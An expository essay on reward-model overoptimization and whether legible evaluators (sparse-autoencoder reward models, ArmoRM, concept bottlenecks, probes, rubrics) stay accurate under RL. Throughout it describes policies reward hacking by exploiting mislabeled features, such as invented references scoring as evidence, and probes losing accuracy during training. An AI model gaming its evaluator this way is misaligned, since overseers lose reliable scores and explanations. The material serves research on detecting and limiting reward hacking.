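# Do Interpretable Reward Models Stay Interpretable When a Policy Is Optimized Against Them?

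## What is a legible reward model, and what does it mean to optimize against one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognize easily but struggle to specify, such as a helpful tone, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Scores can also come from other sources, such as a language model prompted to act as a judge or a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. "Evaluator" is the general term for whatever supplies the score.

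An ordinary reward model returns a score without explaining it. Some researchers build evaluators that also give reasons for their scores, so that a developer can notice a bad reason before training a policy on those scores. But training changes the policy's answers, and in some designs it also changes the internal state that the reasons describe. An explanation that was accurate when someone checked it may therefore be inaccurate by the end of training.

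### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

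Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when both answers in a pair have the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2, so pairs in the wrong order change the weights most. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change it, and a score of 3 means little by itself.

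The loss also doesn't account for why annotators preferred one answer to another. If they mostly preferred informative answers, and those answers were mostly long, a reward model that scores answers by length can fit the data nearly as well as one that scores them by how informative they are.

### Training a policy on the score

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Algorithms differ mainly in how they decide what counts as high. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, and each gets an "advantage":

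advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update applies each answer's advantage to all of its tokens, making the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. Each update also limits the gain from shifting an answer's probability.

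GRPO computes advantages from the scores alone, even if the evaluator gives a full explanation for each one. Two answers in a group with the same total score therefore get the same advantage, even if one earned it for accuracy and the other for a confident tone.

Most training setups add a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the starting model. In its common form the reward becomes

score − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

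where β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive for answers that the policy now writes more often than the starting model would have. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models produce identical distributions and grows as they part. GRPO usually puts this cost into the loss instead of the reward. Either way the penalty measures how far the policy has moved, and carries no information about whether the move was an improvement.

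### Overoptimization

A training score stands in for an objective that developers cannot measure directly. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the true objective and the score the "proxy gap". They argue that every common source of reward has this gap, including human preferences, AI judges and programs that check answers.

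The classic measurement of what follows comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the small models and tracked how the large model scored the policies' answers. The small model's score is the proxy score, and the large model's score, which is not used to optimize the policy, is the reference score.

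The proxy score kept climbing. The reference score climbed at first, then peaked and fell, and this pattern is what "overoptimization" refers to. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the reference score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). A larger reward model had a smaller b, hence a later and higher peak. Policy size mattered much less than one might guess: policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty was a disappointment too. It stopped the policy sooner, much as ending the run early would have, but at any given distance the reference score was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings, and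 that their setup leaves out a further gap, between what annotators mark and what people actually want.

Later work found the same rise and fall with other kinds of evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in direct alignment methods, which have no separate reward model. How far optimization can safely go depends on the preference data behind the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reference model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore adds only a fixed amount to the useful KL budget.

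A reference score can show that a policy has gone wrong without showing which of the evaluator's reasons failed. Legible evaluators might help identify those reasons.

### What makes an evaluator legible

Researchers use several tools to get readable reasons out of an evaluator. Two of them work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that reads one concept, such as deception, from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds the results, and a high total means the concept is probably present. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents the activations using a few features from a very large set, and people can label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a reward model,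 so that a score can be traced to a small number of features.

The other two tools use ordinary language. A judge model is a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. A rubric gives it a list of criteria, often weighted, to mark as met or unmet. In one of Lambert's examples, the rubric for a request for museum exhibits has hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts from different cultures, and looser principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. The principles leave much more room for disagreement than the rules.

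Readable output alone does not make an evaluator legible. For that, three things have to hold, and each is open to test.

For a reward model to be legible, people must be able to understand the reasons for its scores. One way to test this is to give someone the feature labels or criteria and ask them to predict which new answers will trigger each one.

The reasons must also account for the score, which some designs make partly a matter of arithmetic. *IR³* (2026) writes a reward as a sum of terms, each a feature's activation times its weight, so a reader can see how many points each feature contributed. But if a feature labeled "polite" also responds to flattery, the points for a flattering answer add up correctly even though the stated reason is false. The test therefore has to check both whether removing a feature changes the score by the stated amount and whether the label describes what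 activated the feature.

Finally, the reasons must remain true of the answers the policy currently produces. The test is to repeat the earlier checks on new answers throughout training. An evaluator can pass every check on the starting model's answers and fail when they are repeated, and how it fails depends on what the evaluator takes as input.

### Fixed text, moving activations, retrained evaluators

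If an evaluator reads only text and its weights never change, it gives the same score and the same reasons for a given prompt and answer before training and after ten thousand updates to the policy. Its explanation for that text is therefore as accurate as it was before. This rules out erosion, which is the loss of accuracy that occurs when training changes the weights or activations that an explanation is based on. Training the policy changes only which texts the evaluator scores.

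That choice can make an accurate label unreliable. Suppose that a feature labeled "cites evidence" also responds to invented references. Among the starting model's answers that activate the feature, 95% cite real sources, so the label is usually right. But invented references score just as well and are easier to produce, and by the end of training they appear in 60% of the answers that activate it. The label is now right only 40% of the time, though the evaluator has not changed. This is called exploitation, where the policy gains score from cases in which the explanation was already wrong. The error existed at the start but was rare enough that an ordinary accuracy check would have passed the label.

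Even an unchanged evaluator can score the same text differently during training if it reads the policy's own activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three models that a probe might read: the current policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a separate model that processes the policy's text. As long as nobody retrains the frozen copy or the separate model, their activations depend only on the text, so a fixed probe on either one behaves like the fixed text-only evaluator. The current policy's activations for the same text can change with each update to its weights, and the probe's output can change with them.

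Fel and colleagues distinguish two ways a probe's score can influence training. Training on the score can change which answers the policy writes, or it can directly change the score the probe gives a particular answer. The direct route requires gradients to flow from the score through the probe into the policy's weights, and developers can block it by detaching the score. The score for a given answer can still change after detaching, because the policy uses the same weights to write its answers and to produce the activations the probe reads, so any update meant to change the answers may also shift the activations.

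A probe can lose accuracy even when the model isn't rewarded for fooling it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases tested, so the information had survived but its position in the activations had changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It applied one fixed sparse autoencoder to a model at successive stages of reinforcement learning, and the overlap between the active features and those of the starting model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. This shows that readings can change, but not whether any label became false, because different features can become active without their labels being wrong, and the autoencoder left about half of the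 variation in the activations unexplained from the outset.

An evaluator that reads the policy's activations can thus suffer exploitation and erosion in the same run, and a falling detection rate does not reveal which is at work. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, separate them by running the trained policy's answers through the original model as well. If the probe misses bad answers there, on activations that training never touched, the policy has found errors that the probe already had. They then compare the probe's score on the trained model's activations with its score on the original model's activations for the same text. The difference is called representation drift:

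reading on the trained model = reading on the original model + representation drift

When an answer really does contain the behavior that the probe should detect, negative drift means that training has made the reading less accurate.

The remaining arrangement is to retrain the evaluator as the policy changes. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and resume training the policy. This addresses the cause of exploitation, because the new data include the answers that the old reward model scored wrongly. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds should add b · d · log k to the final reference score, if a and b stay constant and the distances add up. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the method with small open models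 and a reference model of 7 billion parameters. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, most of all when they kept the preference data from every earlier round. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four rounds in every design they tried. Wang and colleagues worry that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other may converge on shared blind spots.

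Retraining a legible evaluator changes its weights, which can change what a feature responds to, so a label written for the old version may not fit the new one. Retraining can therefore reduce exploitation while causing erosion, unless people recheck the labels after every round. Wolf and colleagues measured only scores, so their experiment does not show how many labels would still have fit.

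## How are reward models made legible, and are their explanations accurate before any policy is trained?

Developers can make a reward model legible in two ways. They can design it so that every score is computed from named quantities, such as features, ratings or concepts, or they can fit an explanation to an ordinary reward model afterwards. Either kind of explanation can be wrong before reinforcement learning begins, and a policy can later exploit these errors.

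### SARM: a score made of sparse features

The sparse-autoencoder reward model (SARM) uses the first approach. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues build it from a Llama 3 language model in two stages.

First they train a sparse autoencoder on the activations halfway up the model's layers. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, keeping only the K largest and setting the rest to zero:

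z = TopK(W · (x − b))

Training adjusts the weights W and b. A decoder approximately reconstructs x from z, and training reduces the squared error of that reconstruction. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at a time.

The training text is about a billion tokens of web pages, but Zhang and colleagues use only the activation at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark. A reward model has to judge a whole answer, so they wanted features that represent what a passage is about rather than individual words.

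In the second stage they turn this into a reward model. They discard the decoder and every layer above the autoencoder, freeze the encoder's weights, and give each feature i a weight wᵢ. SARM takes the activation at the answer's last token and adds up the active features:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where M is the number of features. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, so nobody has to rate answers for separate qualities.

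Zhang and colleagues labeled the features after the reward model was finished. They ran it on another preference dataset, collected the passages that activated each feature, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. Feature 58353, labeled "Calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.000801, so an activation of 10 adds about 0.008 points. Feature 17289, labeled "Harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.000877.

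A developer can also change a weight by hand. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in a different benchmark. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts but hardly changed for any others, including the rejected answers to the same prompts.

The readable design does not seem to cost accuracy. RewardBench 2, a benchmark of whether reward models score good answers above bad ones, gives these results:

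| Reward model | Overall | Ties | Safety | Factuality | Math | Focus | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B (opaque) | 71.8 | 71.7 | 94.2 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 94.1 | 40.6 |
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 79.6 | 91.3 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 96.0 | 42.5 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 72.5 | 92.9 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 92.5 | 40.6 |
| SARM, random encoder | 68.4 | 64.9 | 88.9 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 88.2 | 38.4 |

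Skywork-Llama-8B is an ordinary reward model built on a Llama model of the same size. SARM has little more than half as many parameters, because half the layers are removed, but it scores higher overall. Much of its lead comes from Ties, a category of questions with several equally good answers. SARM scores slightly lower on safety and factuality.

The bottom two rows are ablations, versions with one component changed. Training the autoencoder on every token instead of on sentence endings lowers the score by 2.1 points, and replacing it with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowers it by 5.2. Pretraining helps, but the random version still scores 68.4 with features that initially had no meaning, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the reasons behind it make sense.

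### Do the labels fit the features?

SARM's explanation gives each feature's exact contribution to the score. No layers come between the features and the score, so deleting a feature's term changes the score by its activation times its weight. The feature labels are less reliable, because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix, unsupervised training offers "no guarantees" that the features will match the concepts people want.

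Some of the paper's own examples fit their labels poorly. GPT-4o labeled feature 60427 "Ethical considerations", yet one of the three passages shown for it only invites the user to ask more questions. A passage under "Derogatory and offensive" advises living frugally and using aliases. The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". Three passages per feature are too few to estimate an error rate, and the paper does not give one. It also does not test whether someone who knows the labels could predict which new answers will activate which features.

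In the second training stage, Zhang and colleagues freeze the encoder but keep training all the layers beneath it, which produce its input. A feature can therefore start responding to different text even though its own weights never change. This erosion would happen before any reinforcement learning. The shift may be small, because three passes through 80,000 pairs in batches of 512 make only about 470 updates, at a low learning rate. But nothing in the loss keeps the activations close to those the autoencoder was trained on.

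GPT-4o labels the features after this stage, so the labels at least describe the finished reward model. The autoencoder's pretraining was supposed to make each feature stand for a single concept, but the shift may have undone that. Comparing the passages that activate each feature before and after the second stage would show whether it did, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training an ordinary reward model on safety preferences before fitting an autoencoder to its activations. They also test the feature labels more strictly. They used 32 features that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety to rank the preference pairs in the training data, reversed the preferences in the top-ranked pairs, and trained new reward models. Accuracy on safety questions dropped substantially, while accuracy on ordinary chat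 barely changed. The feature labels had therefore predicted the effect of an intervention, which a plausible description alone cannot show, although the test covers the 32 features only as a group.

Shi and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with human raters on 500 random features. The two gave identical safety ratings for over 80% of them and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. Both rated the same passages, so the agreement means that GPT-4o reads them much as people do. Those passages may still not represent everything that activates a feature.

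Their approach gives up SARM's exact sum because the autoencoder sits three quarters of the way up the reward model, and the remaining layers transform its activations before producing a score. Developers can still act on such features. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that generates pairs of answers in different formats, finds the autoencoder features that respond to the format, and suppresses them without retraining the reward model.

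### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

A label can also be wrong because the feature tracks something that usually accompanies what the label names. Two of the three passages shown for "Calculations and programming" end with a boxed final answer, a common format in math datasets. The feature may respond to calculation or to the end of a solution. These are hard to tell apart at the last token of an answer, which is the only token SARM reads.

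Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, studied this kind of confusion, though not in SARM. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from a public pool written during GRPO training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these answers and selected the features that differed most between the two groups. The groups separated cleanly on those features, with a silhouette score of 0.79 out of a maximum of 1. A researcher might have concluded from this result alone that the features represented good and bad reasoning.

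Nagilla and colleagues conclude from their controls that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. A simple classifier that used only the words and phrases in the text told the groups apart with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out answers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An answer's length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it contained a boxed answer were together enough for an AUC of 0.70. Of the high-reward answers, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The researchers also applied an existing autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, to the same answers and found no separation, which suggests that the 0.79 came from fitting these particular answers.

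The evidence for completeness specifically is weak. The runs were small and not repeated, and the AUC was 0.70 ± 0.20. The text classifier still scored 0.83 after the researchers removed the answer-format cues, so the groups must also differ in other wording. The safer conclusion is that surface properties of the text could separate the groups, so clean separation is not evidence of a reasoning feature. A direct check for SARM would compare how strongly feature 58353 activates on complete but wrong solutions with how strongly it activates on correct solutions that stop halfway.

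### Ratings and concepts chosen in advance

Some of these errors come from labeling features after the model has learned them. The alternative is to choose the concepts first and train the model to predict them.

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, is an early example of an interpretable reward model that later work often uses for comparison. The paper motivates the design with a hypothetical reward model whose score is 40% helpfulness and 60% length. Developers who could see that split could remove the length component.

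ArmoRM starts from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model with frozen weights. A linear layer on top predicts 19 ratings, such as correctness, honesty and code readability, that people or AI judges had given to answers in existing datasets. A small network called a gate then looks at the prompt alone and decides how much each rating should count:

score = g₁(prompt) · r₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) · r₁₉

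The weights g are nonnegative and sum to 1. They vary with the prompt, so safety can count for a lot when a prompt could lead to harm and for little when it is about algebra. The gate that sets these weights is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. They chose the multiple that made the correlation with verbosity zero on the answers in UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. On the original RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters.

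Some of ArmoRM's reasons explain little. Two of the 19 ratings are an overall score and an overall quality rating, so points from them don't explain why an answer is good or bad. Two others are both called helpfulness, but one comes from human annotators and the other from GPT-4 under a different rubric. The gate's weights have no explanation because a network with three hidden layers produces them. The correction for verbosity holds only for answers like those in UltraFeedback, and the correlation with verbosity can return on other answers. RewardBench doesn't measure any of this because it only tests which answer gets the higher total.

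Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, try to fix several of these problems, including the lack of a check on the individual ratings. They build on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to make the final prediction. Their model uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, coherence, truthfulness and safety. Like ArmoRM, it computes the overall score as a weighted sum with weights that depend on the prompt, but it also gives each concept score a variance that represents its uncertainty.

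Training covers the concepts and the preferences at the same time:

loss = cross-entropy on preferences + cross-entropy on concept labels

Cross-entropy is the penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and the Bradley-Terry loss is one instance of it. A concept label records which of two answers is better in one respect, such as coherence. By default, the two terms have equal weight.

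Ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues let the model's uncertainty decide which labels to buy. For each missing label they estimate the expected information gain:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

where the predictions come from several plausible versions of the model. Suppose that one version gives a 90% chance that answer A is more honest and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has about 0.47 bits, so the label is worth about 0.53 bits. If both versions say 50%, the gain is zero. The method therefore spends its budget where a label could settle a disagreement, and passes over cases that every version finds equally hard to call.

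Over five repetitions, this raised concept accuracy faster than choosing labels at random, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. Two details limit what the result means for real reward models. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so concept accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4o. Laguna and colleagues also generated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the ten concepts, so the concepts explain every preference by design, whereas human preferences may depend on things that are not on the list.

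### When a concept score carries something else

A concept score can be highly accurate and still carry information about something other than its concept. Suppose a model has to predict whether at least one of two concepts is present. It might give concept 1 a score of 0.1 when both are absent and 0.3 when only concept 2 is present. With a cutoff of 0.5, both scores correctly count as "absent", so concept 1 looks perfectly accurate. But the final layer can use the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 to detect concept 2. Researchers call this concept leakage. In a reward model, the "helpfulness" score might rise with an answer's length, and the final layer would then reward length through that score.

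Leakage depends partly on how the two halves of the model learn. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts that researchers first found it in 2021 in models that learn concepts and final predictions jointly. Others then found it in models that learn the concepts first and fit the final layer to the predicted scores. Joint training minimizes

loss = λ · concept loss + task loss

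and a small λ leaves the model freer to store whatever helps the task.

Replacing the predicted concept scores with the true ones exposes leakage. A model that relies on the concepts should do at least as well as before, while one that relies on hidden information gets worse. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, applied this test to two models with nearly identical concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%) and task accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%). Given the true concepts, the first model did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts from the start, while the second fell 30 percentage points short of that baseline. The main difference was that the first model stored each concept as a probability and the second as an unbounded number, which leaves more room for extra information.

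Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly:

leakage of concept i = max(0, I(predicted concept i; label) − I(true concept i; label)) / H(label)

H is the uncertainty about the task label, and I, the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. The measure is zero when the predicted score reveals no more about the label than the true concept would. Across eight datasets, its correlation with the accuracy lost in the replacement test ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage was traced to four causes: too little weight on the concept loss, scores that can hold more detail than the labels, missing concepts, and a final layer too simple for the real relationship. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and past a certain point the model stopped learning its task properly.

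All of these experiments used tables or images, so applying their results to reward models takes some inference. Laguna and colleagues train jointly and use continuous concept scores, both of which make leakage more likely. They mention the risk in their appendix but don't measure it. Their use of probability distributions for the scores may not reduce leakage. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a probabilistic concept bottleneck had about twice the leakage of a plain one (0.108 against 0.052), though this was a single run on image data. Low leakage also doesn't prove that the concepts explain the output, since the lowest figure in that paper, 0.002, came from a model that predicts the label from the image and largely bypasses its concepts.

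ArmoRM has some protection against leakage because the Bradley-Terry loss trains only the gate and cannot change the 19 ratings. The gate is a possible leak, though. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts any direct path from the input to the final prediction as a route for leakage. But ArmoRM's gate and the weights in Laguna and colleagues' model depend only on the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt get the same weights. Information about an answer can therefore reach the score only through the ratings or concepts.

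SARM is more exposed to leakage because its second stage has no concept loss. This corresponds to λ = 0 in the formula above, so the preference loss can reshape the activations that feed into the frozen encoder. The comparison is loose, since SARM's features have no true labels to measure leakage against. But in both cases, training will tend to put extra information into a feature if that information helps predict preferences.

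Ordinary benchmarks won't reveal leakage because, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, it does not directly harm a model's performance. The paper recommends checking how well concepts that should be irrelevant predict the outcome, and whether a few predicted concepts predict it better than the same concepts' true values do. In a reward model, one could test whether the readability score alone predicts preferences better than true readability labels do. None of the three papers on SARM, ArmoRM and concept bottleneck reward models reports such a test.

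### Explaining an opaque reward model from outside

The designs so far require a new reward model. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead tried to describe the ones they already had. They search for a written rubric that makes a judge model agree with a given reward model. A language model proposes rubrics, the judge applies each one to pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning favors the rubrics that bring the judge's preferences closest to the reward model's, as measured by the KL divergence between the two sets of preference probabilities. If both models prefer answer A with 90% probability, the divergence is zero. If the judge's probability is 60% instead, the divergence is about 0.23.

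The rubrics revealed preferences a developer would want to know about. The rubric for a reward model that learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users ranked concrete output above accuracy, calling it "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favored a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. A rubric for a reward model that learned from expert annotators put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. In a test with web pages, a reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons didn't work.

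On new pairs, the first population's rubrics agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That leaves roughly one preference in four unexplained. The rubrics and the reward model can also agree for different reasons. For instance, if confident answers in the data are usually concrete too, one could favor confidence and the other concreteness, and they would still usually agree.

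The search also made the rubrics less explicit. Early ones had detailed rules, such as a cap on the total score for answers with invented citations. Later ones dropped most of the rules and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreement with the reward model went up. Sodhi and colleagues present this as a welcome simplification, but it also makes the scoring less legible. Although the criteria are still readable, readers can no longer add up the points, because the step from criteria to score again happens inside a language model.

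Another approach is to break the reward model's score into contributions from each part of the network, which Nadaf's (2026) software toolkit *reward-lens* does. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its final activations, and those activations are the sum of what each block of the network added. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per block, plus a small remainder for the input and a constant. Nadaf compared these contributions with a causal test that replaces one block's activations on the preferred answer with those on the rejected answer, reruns the rest of the network, and records how much the score changes.

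The two methods disagreed. For one pair of answers scored by a Skywork reward model, the last layer's feed-forward block made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, yet swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first layer's feed-forward block changed the score by 30 points. The average rank correlation between the methods was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The exact values mean little, because each average covers only three pairs of answers, and for ArmoRM the toolkit by default averages the 19 ratings and ignores the gate. The disagreement makes sense, since every later block depends on what the first ones compute, while other paths can compensate when a late block is swapped.

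SARM's sum is safer in one respect, because no further computation follows it. But the sum doesn't show which part of the answer activated a feature, and a policy can change only the answer.

### No policy training so far

None of these studies trained a policy, so their accuracy figures don't cover answers from a policy trained to raise the score, and the explanations could not be rechecked on such answers. Zhang and colleagues credit SARM with better "alignment performance" than conventional reward models, but they measured performance on RewardBench 2. Their appendix adds more example features and tests of the autoencoder's settings, but no policy training. The AAAI proceedings version of *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* reports the same numbers and also trains no policy. Wang, Xiong and colleagues evaluated ArmoRM only on RewardBench, and Laguna and colleagues measured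 only concept and preference accuracy.

Two of the groups describe the missing experiment, but neither had run it when they published. Sodhi and colleagues propose editing an unwanted preference out of a rubric, training a policy against the edited version, and checking whether the policy's behavior changes as intended. Nadaf suggests leaving one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, using the toolkit to predict which quality a policy will sacrifice, and then training a policy to test the prediction.

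## Why can optimization make an accurate explanation false?

Training a policy favors answers with higher scores, and this alone makes the evaluator's errors more common, even if the policy doesn't understand the evaluator and the evaluator doesn't change. How much the errors grow, and which ones grow most, depends on how they are distributed across answers.

### Selecting high scores also selects errors

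Suppose that an evaluator's score is the sum of an answer's true value and an error:

score = true value + error

Suppose that, across the starting model's answers, the true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator's error is independent of the true value and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.25. This is a good evaluator, since its score has a correlation of 0.89 with the true value and is as likely to be too low as too high on a random answer.

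Now take 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score. The score has a variance of 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 Gaussian draws lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner scores about 3.62. When the parts of a score are independent and Gaussian, each part's expected share of a high score equals its share of the variance:

expected contribution = score · (variance of the part / variance of the score)

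Error makes up a fifth of the variance, so about 0.72 of the winner's 3.62 points are error.

Suppose the evaluator is also legible, and its score is the sum of points from ten named features. Nine features have good labels, and each contributes an independent error with a variance of 0.01. The tenth, labeled "cites evidence", also responds to invented references, and its error has a variance of 0.16.

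| Part of the score | Variance | Expected points in the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| Error in "cites evidence" | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Errors in the other nine features together | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Total | 1.25 | 3.62 |

A developer who checked "cites evidence" on random answers would find that it gave the right number of points on average. In the winning answer, however, it gives 0.46 points too many, which is 64% of the whole error. Its typical error is four times that of any other feature, but it adds 16 times as many unearned points because the contribution depends on the variance, which is the square of the typical error.

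The breakdown therefore has the largest errors where a label was least accurate, and an average accuracy across all the labels doesn't show this. Making the "cites evidence" label as accurate as the others would cut the winner's error from 0.72 to 0.31 points, while making one of the other nine perfect would cut it only to 0.70.

Checking features one at a time can also miss errors with a common cause. If the nine good features all respond slightly to a confident tone, their errors rise and fall together. Nine perfectly correlated errors with a variance of 0.01 each have a combined variance of 0.81, compared with 0.09 if they were independent. Error would then account for about half of the winner's score, though each of the nine labels would look as accurate as before. ArmoRM's designers found a shared error of this kind in their model, where most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity.

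### From one selection to many updates

Reinforcement learning repeatedly shifts probability toward answers that score well, rather than keeping the best of 1,000, but the outcome in the Gaussian example is similar. A policy that best balances the score against a KL penalty of strength β gains 1/β in true value and 0.25/β in error. A fifth of the gain in score is therefore still error, and 64% of that error comes from one feature.

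*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes the average of a trait in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success, or in this case with reward. In the paper's toy example, a policy was trained by GRPO with a reward that depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that happened to correlate with quality still became more common, and a trait that correlated with poor quality became rarer. An evaluator's error that is independent of the true value always has a positive covariance with the score, even without such a coincidence, because the error is part of the score.

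The toy policy also showed a limit. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however well it would have paid. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that combines how common a behavior is with how well it pays. Under GRPO, a behavior's weight in the policy grows with each batch by

gain in log-weight = c · (share of answers with the behavior) · (mean advantage of those answers)

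where c is a constant of the training setup. Using both quantities predicted how behaviors changed during reinforcement learning better than their starting frequency did alone. By this formula, an error in 5% of answers with a mean advantage of 1 gains as much per batch as a behavior in half of all answers with a mean advantage of 0.1. It then gains faster as it spreads, for as long as the advantage lasts. Invented references that a reviewer dismissed as rare could grow in just this way.

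Training a policy against a reward model spreads errors that depend on something in the text that the policy can write again. Chance errors can decide a single selection but have little effect on what the policy learns. If a judge's verdicts on the same text vary by chance, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will often be one that received a lucky verdict. The policy cannot learn to repeat that luck, so over many updates such errors mostly add noise.

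### When errors have heavy tails

In the Gaussian example, selection made the explanation less accurate, but the selected answer still has a true value of 2.90, far above the average answer. This effect alone therefore doesn't explain the falling reference scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Errors that are occasionally enormous could be another cause.

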